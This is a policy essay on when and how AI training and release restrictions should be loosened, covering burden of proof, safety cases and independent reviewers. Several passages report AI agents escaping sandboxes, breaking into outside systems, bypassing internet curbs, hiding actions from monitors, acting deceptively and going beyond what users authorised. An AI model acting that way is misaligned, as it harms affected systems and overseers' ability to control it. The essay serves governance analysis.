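Finke's July 2026 paper goes further than the if-then literature on the question of when to loosen. He proposes four tests for any condition that would raise the international cap on training computation:

- *Accuracy* is how well the condition captures whether the risks have been dealt with, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer, or when someone tries to prevent its fulfilment.
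- *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell without ambiguity that the condition holds, using evidence that all signatories trust.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is how far states keep control of their own affairs, including a plausible way out if they change their minds about AI.
- *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He then grades seven types of condition.

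| Type of condition | What would loosen the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | All parties consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A date arrives and the parties do not vote for an extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A state withdraws because of events it considers exceptional | Low | Low | High | Medium |
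| Absence of AI incidents | AI systems still in use cause no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI project | States create a joint development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research and society's defences advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deferral | The parties write the condition at a later stage | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

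The grades are one author's qualitative judgement, and some are disputable. For example, Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused a harm. He adds that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. It is easy to verify that a global project exists, but if the condition requires a particular state to join, that state can keep the cap in place by staying out.

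The main trade-off is between accuracy and verifiability. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but this does not show whether AI has become safer. Progress in preparedness bears directly on the risk, so people will disagree about whether there has been enough.

Whether a system meets a criterion can depend on who tests it, as a trial that Finke describes shows. Testers with a good incentive tried for a fixed time to make a protected AI system produce harmful output on ten test cases. They spent about 3,000 hours and succeeded on many individual cases, but no tester succeeded on all ten. When the system's makers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards on all ten cases within five days. If the criterion had been that no tester could defeat all ten, the system would have passed with the first group and failed with the second.

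A council of experts could judge progress instead, but the signatories would have to agree on what to ask it. If they asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, some states might reject the answer because they worried more about unemployment or were more willing to take risks. A narrower question, such as whether researchers can explain all of a model's outputs by its internal concepts, would be easier to settle but would cover only part of the danger.

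The best type of condition depends on how much weight accuracy gets. Finke does not convert the grades to numbers, but a crude conversion would count high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. With equal weights, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, and progress in preparedness gets 8. If accuracy counts double, preparedness leads with 11 and no other type scores above 10. Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as people feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from developing it safely.

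The parties could start the restrictions at once and choose the criteria for loosening them later. The first stage would last until they agreed on a specification for loosening, and by then they would have seen how the cap affected safety research. Finke takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they were certain enough to commit to particular measures. He includes this deferral in the agreement he recommends.

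Leaving the condition for later negotiation is sensible if nobody can yet write an accurate one, but it weakens the promise to loosen. In the vetted-access example, suppliers would not know which repairs would eventually count, so they would have less reason to pay for any. A party that preferred to keep the restriction could also obstruct the negotiation.

### How companies restarted after their 2026 pauses

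In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

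According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the large run would wait while smaller ones tested the safeguards and produced "more evidence of alignment", that is, evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI did not say how much evidence it needed or name an outside judge. It restarted the run on 28 August, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs.

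The same announcement contains a much more exact rule for stopping. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI could have written its restart condition the same way, specifying who judges, how long they have and what happens if they remain unsure.

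An exact rule still needs people to follow it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

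OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. This time it set two conditions for resuming the other work: confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. An outsider with access could check the first. The second required tests but did not specify what results would allow a restart. OpenAI was less specific in a statement in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), promising to resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards were in place.

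OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, which implies that it counted from the day of the incident.

During the red-teaming, teams of AI agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI reported that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. That could serve as a pass mark, but OpenAI published it three weeks after the restart, and it is lenient because a route that was difficult to use or easy to notice would not count against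 the system.

OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the condition. On 22 October, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs.

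Anthropic also paused work after security incidents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a fourth from its own testing. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the models in all four cases were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities.

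Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. It also stopped using higher-risk RL environments on those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* lists the changes Anthropic made before restarting. For the outside tests, it added a detector that halts a test if the model tries to escape, and it required testers to isolate their systems, cut off internet access by default and watch the model throughout. For the RL environments, it added a system to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring. By 31 August, the outside tests had resumed and most of the environments were back in use, but some still awaited human review or further changes.

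These measures are more concrete than OpenAI's "more evidence of alignment". But Anthropic revealed the training pause after most of it had ended, so the public never had a restart condition to hold the company to. Anthropic decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough.

In mid-August, Anthropic held that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That comes close to the sufficient condition that if-then commitments lack. This condition's value depends on whether the company can detect a dangerous model in time, and Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents, but still has difficulty identifying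 the most worrying behaviour reliably before release.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). His statement combines a date that is easy to verify with a condition that only Anthropic can judge.

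It may be unfair to expect a precise criterion from a company that has just discovered a breach, because its staff do not yet know what went wrong and publishing a detailed list of weaknesses could help attackers. These reasons are weaker for a planned delay of several weeks, because the company has time to decide what results it needs and can give those criteria to an outside reviewer in confidence.

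### Two older thresholds

In December 2012, the US Federal Reserve replaced a date with a measured condition. It had held its main interest rate close to zero for four years and had expected to keep it there until at least mid-2015. It now promised to keep it there at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided that expected inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 percent and longer-term expectations remained stable. Unemployment was then a little under 8 percent.

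The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a separate agency, published the unemployment rate every month, so anyone could follow progress towards the threshold. Reaching the threshold would not compel the Fed to act. Its chair, Ben Bernanke, told Congress in July 2013 that the figures were thresholds and not triggers.

Unemployment fell faster than Fed officials had forecast. Part of the fall came from people giving up looking for work, since the official rate does not count them as unemployed, so the rate had become a poorer guide to the labour market's health. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the Fed dropped the 6.5 percent threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of its rate-setting committee, voted against the new wording because he thought it would weaken the credibility of the Fed's commitment to its inflation target.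 Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent the next month, but the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, when it was about 5 percent.

The Fed kept its promise not to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold. If the threshold had required a rise, the Fed would have had to raise rates in spring 2014, while inflation was below its 2 percent target. The permissive wording seems to have prevented that mistake, but it also meant that anyone who had planned for higher rates at 6.5 percent unemployment waited about twenty months longer than expected.

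The European Union's plan for relaxing its limit on liquids in aircraft cabins was closer to a condition about safety technology. After a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives was discovered in August 2006, the EU let passengers carry liquids through security only in containers of up to 100 millilitres from that November, with a few exceptions such as medicines. It intended to relax the limit once airports could screen liquids for explosives, and in 2010 it set dates for doing so. Airports were to start screening certain duty-free liquids carried by transfer passengers in April 2011 and to screen all liquids by April 2013.

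The EU missed both dates. It abandoned the first in 2011 because several governments and airports were not ready, and replaced the second with a gradual programme that began with duty-free purchases and medicines in January 2014. Later, scanners that produce 3D images allowed some airports to accept larger containers. An airport could relax the limit only if it had equipment certified to the required standard. This looks like a good criterion because it was based on the ability to detect explosives and did not let airports judge their own machines.

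The certification was less reliable than it had seemed. On 1 September 2024, the EU restored the 100-millilitre limit at airports with the new scanners, saying the reason was a technical problem with the equipment, not a new threat. In July 2025, more than ten months later, it cleared an updated scanner from one manufacturer for containers of up to two litres. Until then, airports that had paid for the new machines had to enforce the old limit.

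## Who must prove what, and what happens if nobody decides

Under the EU's rule on cabin liquids, manufacturers had to submit their scanners for testing, the scanners had to meet a set standard, and the 100-millilitre limit stayed at any airport without a certified scanner. An AI restriction also needs rules on who produces the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if nobody decides or the evidence is evenly balanced. People often treat these as a single question when they argue about the burden of proof.

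### Each choice can decide the outcome

In the vetted-access example, suppose that defences are adequate and that a good test of them costs 1 unit. The rule stays unless somebody shows that lifting it is safe. If the developer has to produce the evidence, it pays for the test because it expects to profit from the release. If the regulator has to produce it and has no testing budget, nobody runs the test, so the rule stays even though the defences are adequate.

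The standard of proof can matter just as much. Suppose everyone agrees after a test that there is still a 3 percent chance the defences are inadequate. A regulator that must be 95 percent sure lifts the rule, while one that must be 99 percent sure keeps it. American and English courts decide most civil cases on whether a claim is more likely true than not. That standard would be reckless here, because it would allow a release at a 40 percent chance of inadequacy, where the expected loss is 70 units.

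The default applies if the regulator's panel splits evenly or has too few staff to read what the developer sent. If the restriction stays until the regulator approves a release, the developer has to wait, however good its evidence. If the restriction lapses unless the regulator objects within 60 days, anyone can soon use the model.

The party that must produce the evidence usually also loses if the evidence is inconclusive, but a legislature can assign these two burdens to different parties. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The company had to submit the safety data it had but generally did not have to run new tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's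 estimate that about 15 percent of the notices included health or safety test data. Congress reversed the default in 2016, so the EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before production starts. Many reviews have since taken much longer than 90 days.

### How much a test can prove

Suppose that before testing there is a 20 percent chance that defences are inadequate. A test passes 95 percent of adequate defences and 10 percent of inadequate ones. In 1,000 such situations, defences would be adequate in 800, and 760 of those would pass. Of the 200 inadequate ones, 20 would pass. The chance that defences are inadequate after a pass is therefore

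20 / (20 + 760) ≈ 2.6 percent.

This is below the 5 percent threshold, so one pass justifies lifting the rule. A failure would raise the chance to 82 percent. Without the test, the regulator should keep the rule, and society gains nothing. With the test, society gains 10 units in the 78 percent of cases that end in a pass and loses 200 in the 2 percent of all cases where the pass is wrong. The average gain is 3.8 units before the cost of testing.

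The same result is less convincing to someone who was more worried at the start.

| Chance of inadequacy before testing | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.6 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 9.5 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 29.6 percent | 4.2 percent |

One pass is enough for anyone who initially puts the chance that the defence is inadequate below one in three. Two officials can therefore accept the same test and the same 5 percent standard and still disagree about lifting the rule. A drafter can settle that disagreement in advance by requiring two passes, which would satisfy even an official who started at 80 percent. However, about 10 percent of adequate defences would fail at least one of the two tests.

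The second pass provides this much evidence only if the tests are independent. Suppose half of the wrong passes come from a software flaw that the test never covers, so defences with that flaw pass every time. An official who initially put the chance of inadequacy at 50 percent would still put it at 5.5 percent after two passes, which is slightly too high. A different kind of test would be more useful than repeating the same one.

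### The argument over precaution

People who want developers to prove safety often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can accept this and still carry the burden of proof itself. The strong form appears in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and environmental campaigners, which puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity.

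Licensing of medicines already works this way, since a company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. A good practical reason to do the same with AI is that the developer has the model and the staff who understand it, so it can usually produce evidence about the model more cheaply than anyone else. A developer that can proceed without evidence also has less reason to look for any, as the chemical notices suggest.

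The opposing view starts from liberty. A state that stops people from doing something owes them a reason, and nobody can prove that a general-purpose technology is harmless. Officials who fear blame also tend to find the evidence insufficient, so giving them the benefit of the doubt reinforces that bias. Requiring them to keep justifying the restriction at least makes them consider its downsides.

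Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the strong principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks, including regulation. In his view, people who think it gives clear advice usually consider only the risks that come most easily to mind. In the vetted-access example, keeping the model from most defenders leaves some flaws for attackers to find. Suppose the original 10 units left out this harm, and that lifting the rule would prevent another 10 units of harm. Lifting it would then be the better choice whenever the chance of inadequacy was below 10 percent, and an official who started at 50 percent would need only one pass.

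This is a strong objection to a principle that counts only the harms of acting, but it doesn't show that the restrictor should carry the burden. Even when the harms of not acting are counted too, a very large harm from release still calls for strong evidence. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes.

The burden of proof can therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The US Food and Drug Administration generally lets a company start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the agency objects, but the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. A trial exposes a limited number of volunteers under supervision, so a mistake at that stage does less damage.

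OpenAI proposed something similar for AI in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested capability limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. He did not specify the first limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, took up the idea and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

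The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers but leaves open who would enforce the limits, so developers would not know whom they had to convince.

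The burden of proof could also shift over time. The developer might have to prove safety for the first three years, after which the regulator would have to show that the restriction was still needed. This gives the regulator time to study the risk and a reason to do so. But a restricted model produces little evidence about what the public would do with it, so three years without incidents may mean only that the restriction worked. If the regulator had learned nothing by then, it would have to lift the restriction for lack of proof.

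### Consensus, and capabilities that should stay restricted

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence doesn't say who must prove that its conditions have been met, or who judges whether the scientific consensus and public support it demands exist. A developer can run tests but can't produce a consensus, and people could argue indefinitely about which scientists count as relevant. The public might mean voters in one country or people everywhere. OpenAI has used similarly open wording about AI that improves itself without human involvement. The company wrote that the decision whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

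It would be unfair to judge a short public appeal as if it were a finished law. Requiring consensus also prevents any single company from meeting the condition by choosing favourable tests. A legislature that adopted the idea could set the share of researchers who must agree, ask a scientific academy to survey a named group of them, and use its own vote as the measure of public support. Without such a procedure, the prohibition stays in place by default.

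Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a global halt on frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk, and they think reaching that confidence could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of the current course. They also doubt that society can rely on better defences, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If they are right, a rule that loosens restrictions only once defences catch up may never take effect.

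Some people conclude that developers should never release certain capabilities, and the testing figures give this view some support. If a wrong release did 1 million units of harm instead of 200, lifting the restriction would be worthwhile only if the chance of inadequacy was below 0.001 percent. Five independent passes would be enough to bring the chance down from 20 percent to below that level. But if the test had the blind spot described earlier, no number of passes would bring it below about 1.4 percent. Requiring the developer to prove safety would then amount to a permanent ban, unless someone found a better kind of evidence.

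The main objection is that other developers usually gain the same capability, and restricting one company protects less once its competitors have released it. A permanent ban therefore needs to bind every developer that could build the system. It should also be openly permanent, because if it came with a condition that nobody expected to be met, suppliers would spend money trying to meet it.

### How the EU's Article 52 allots the burden

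A developer that wants to contest the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk must follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. It must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. With the notification, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception to the presumption. The Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", but the article neither defines this standard nor sets a deadline for the Commission's answer.

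The Commission can also designate a model itself, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A good argument that the developer had from the start but made badly would not qualify. The Commission must take the request into account but can choose whether to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again. If it never acts on the request, the designation stays.

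This route covers only models that the Commission designated. Article 52 has no equivalent for a developer that tried and failed to rebut the presumption. The annex's criteria also concern factors such as a model's size, capabilities and number of users, so a developer could hardly win reassessment by showing that society's defences had improved.

The waiting period and the requirement to give new reasons protect the Commission from repeated requests. This is sensible when a wrong refusal does only moderate harm, as here, where classification adds duties but does not take a model off the market. The same procedure would be much harsher in the vetted-access example, where a developer might have to wait six months to point out an error and then get no answer.

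### Safety cases before training continues

A developer can meet its burden of proof with a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to training as well as deployment. Unlike a checklist, a safety case makes the developer responsible for considering dangers the regulator did not list. Its disadvantage is that whoever writes the argument also selects the evidence.

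On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents reached a public chatbot during training, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

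IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. Suppose three reviewers, judging independently, would each approve an unsafe run 30 percent of the time and block a safe one 10 percent of the time. All three would approve an unsafe run 2.7 percent of the time, but at least one would block a safe run 27 percent of the time. Managers who read the same document and work for the same company are unlikely to be that independent, so the protection against unsafe runs would be weaker than in this example.

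The proposal also requires a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it in time. This default would have helped on 20 September, when staff had to stop the run by hand. The guidelines are less specific about how convincing a safety case must be, and they covered only RL training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

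OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, though its Safety Advisory Group may review them and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the September proposal would be enough, but thought full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

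### Thirty days without a finding

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House) created a voluntary review on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that general release usually comes after the partner stage, so the public may wait longer.

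The order does not require the government to reach a finding within the 30 days and specifies no consequence if it fails to do so. It also states that nothing in its review provisions authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. Therefore, if the period ends without a finding, the order itself does not stop the developer from going ahead.

In practice, a developer might still hesitate. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a separate export power to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic took them down for everyone. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI, at the administration's request, also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers for a time. A company that released a model on day 31 against officials' wishes could reasonably fear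 similar treatment.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. She wants release by default, and wants the government to name a legal power and give written reasons if it continues a restriction. The detailed framework, which the administration finalised in early August, may contain such a rule, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

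De Mooy's default would give the agencies a strong reason to finish on time. It is also risky, because a missed deadline is not evidence that a model is safe. In the vetted-access example, it would allow an untested release even if the chance of inadequate defences was well above the 5 percent threshold. A better rule for such cases would allow one short extension, with published reasons, and then require a named official to decide.

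Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. Both could be right, since a reckless developer may skip a voluntary review and a cooperative one may face political pressure by taking part.

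### Who has the evidence

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, including training data, intermediate versions and records of what agents did. If they also choose which results to submit, a pass is weaker evidence. Suppose the developer in the vetted-access example can run the test five times in private and submit only a pass. Inadequate defences would pass at least once 41 percent of the time, and adequate ones almost always would. If the chance that the defences were inadequate was 20 percent before testing, the submitted pass would lower it only to 9.3 percent, whereas a pass on a test run only once would lower it to 2.6 percent. The regulator could prevent this by making developers register every test before they run it, as medical researchers do with many clinical trials.

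Developers sometimes act on evidence even when doing so is against their own interest. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its tests found that the model was more deceptive than the previous one and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. But a regulator can't assume that every company will run such tests or disclose the results.

Outsiders can examine more of the evidence if the developer gives them access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one, Apollo Research. Apollo gets access to unreleased models, training data and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what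 it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

Nobody has comparable evidence about society's defences. Software suppliers know which flaws they have fixed, and hospitals and banks know which fixes they have installed. Intelligence agencies may know about attacks they will not discuss. A developer can test its model against common software, but it can't inspect a hospital's network. If it has to prove the whole condition, it may fail to do so even when defences are good. A regulator that had to prove those defences inadequate would lack the same information.

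The June order set up a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute repairs. The clearinghouse could have more information than any one of its members, but participation is voluntary and the order does not task it with judging whether defences are ready.

A drafter could divide the burden of proof according to who can get the evidence. The developer would have to show what its model can do and submit the results of every registered test. A public body would report every six months on how many serious flaws remained unfixed in widely used software. If the developer's results were missing, the restriction would stay. If the public body missed its report, the regulator would have to decide on the developer's evidence alone. Otherwise, the public body could keep the restriction in place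 forever by not collecting the figures.

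## Independent bodies that decide whether the condition is met

Good figures on software defences don't help much if the regulator reading them is biased. A regulator that fears blame may keep the vetted-access rule whatever the figures show, and one under commercial pressure may lift it before the figures justify doing so. A legislature that expects either problem can give the decision to someone else. Suppliers then have more reason to believe the promise to lift the rule, provided the new decision-maker is less biased and nobody can easily reclaim the power to decide.

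### Rogoff's central banker

The best-known analysis of this remedy comes from monetary policy. A government that wants more employment than the economy can sustain is tempted to create unexpected inflation, which makes labour cheaper for a while. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable prices than society does. People know that this banker is less tempted to create inflation, so they expect less of it.

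The appointment also has a cost, which a simplified version of the model shows. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, and *u* a random shock to employment. Employment then differs from its normal level by

*y* = π − πᵉ + *u*.

The banker sees the shock and chooses inflation π to make (*y* − *k*)² + *a*π² as small as possible. Here *y* is how far employment is above normal, *k* is how far above normal society would like it to be, and *a* is the banker's weight on inflation. If people forecast the banker's behaviour correctly, average inflation is *k*/*a*, and a share *a*/(1 + *a*) of each shock falls on employment. A higher weight therefore lowers average inflation but leaves workers more exposed to recessions.

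Suppose *k* is 2, society's own weight on inflation is 1, and the shocks have a variance of 4.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Share of each shock that employment absorbs | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as society's) | 2 | 50 percent | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 80 percent | 7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 percent | 8 |

The banker who cares only about inflation never cushions a shock, and so does worse than the one who gives inflation a weight of 4. Rogoff showed more generally that the ideal weight is large but finite.

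Lars Svensson found a better remedy in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The government appoints a banker who shares society's priorities, but sets the banker's inflation target below the level it wants by the amount of the expected bias. With a target of −2 in the example, average inflation is zero, employment absorbs only half of each shock, and the average loss falls to 6. The result depends on the government knowing the size of the bias, and Svensson's simplest version assumes that high unemployment in one year doesn't carry over to the next.

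Overcorrection is also a problem with the vetted-access rule. An unbiased reviewer would lift the rule when *p*, the chance that defences are inadequate, is below 5 percent. A legislature that counts only a fifth of the harm would lift it when *p* is below 25 percent. If the legislature appoints a reviewer who gives harm three times its actual weight, the threshold falls to 1.7 percent, and the reviewer would keep the rule even after the suppliers' repairs.

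A reviewer whose only job is to prevent harm would ignore the benefits of lifting the rule and refuse if there were any risk. A reviewer that depends on developers for its income is biased towards lifting the rule. If a favourable verdict brings it future contracts that it values at 20 units, on top of the 10 units that society gains, it lifts the rule whenever the risk is below 15 percent.

### Designing the reviewer

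Svensson's result suggests that the legislature should correct the mandate before looking for reviewers with unusual priorities. The legislature could itself weigh the possible harm against the benefits lost to delay, publish the 5 percent threshold, and ask the reviewer only to estimate *p*. The reviewer then wouldn't have to decide how much a year without the technology matters. The legislature would need to revisit the threshold if the benefits or possible harms changed.

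Rogoff's banker is useful only if the government can't dismiss the banker whenever it wants more inflation, so the rules on appointment and removal matter. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law lets the president remove them only for cause. A reviewer of AI restrictions would need similar protection, because pressure on the reviewer will be greatest just before a verdict. Long terms also protect bad appointees, so it helps if several bodies share the appointments and the terms end in different years.

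There is good evidence that funding affects what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. A regulator could make all the same changes by paying reviewers from a levy on all AI developers, assigning them by lottery and rechecking some of their work.

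A reviewer also needs access to models and incident records. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A reviewer limited to two days might have reached a verdict based on the incomplete records.

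Employees can reveal gaps too, if they feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a law protecting such conversations would clarify what employees can say.

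The binding power a reviewer needs depends on whether people expect the regulator to loosen restrictions too early or too late. A veto can prevent early loosening but not delay, which requires the power to order that restrictions be loosened. An advisory verdict can still influence a regulator that has to explain publicly why it disagreed.

The reviewer needs a deadline, because it could otherwise keep a restriction in place by never reporting. Missing the deadline should have a consequence, such as the case passing to a second panel. If the reviewer publishes its reasons, outsiders can check whether it applied the original standard or a new one. It can put the details of unfixed flaws in a confidential annex.

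An *appeal* can correct mistakes, but developers have more reason to appeal than the scattered people whom a wrong release would harm. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 5 percent of inadequate defences, and developers appeal every refusal. If the appeal panel reverses one refusal in five, in effect at random, 24 percent of inadequate defences are eventually approved. An appeal panel therefore needs as much expertise as the reviewer, and somebody should be responsible for appealing against approvals.

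### The committee on recombinant DNA

Restrictions on recombinant DNA research in the United States were introduced and then relaxed during the 1970s and early 1980s. The technique transfers genes from one species into the cells of another. In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until the hazards had been assessed. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met in February 1975, the day after a conference at Asilomar in California. About 150 people at the conference had discussed the risks and recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable precautions.

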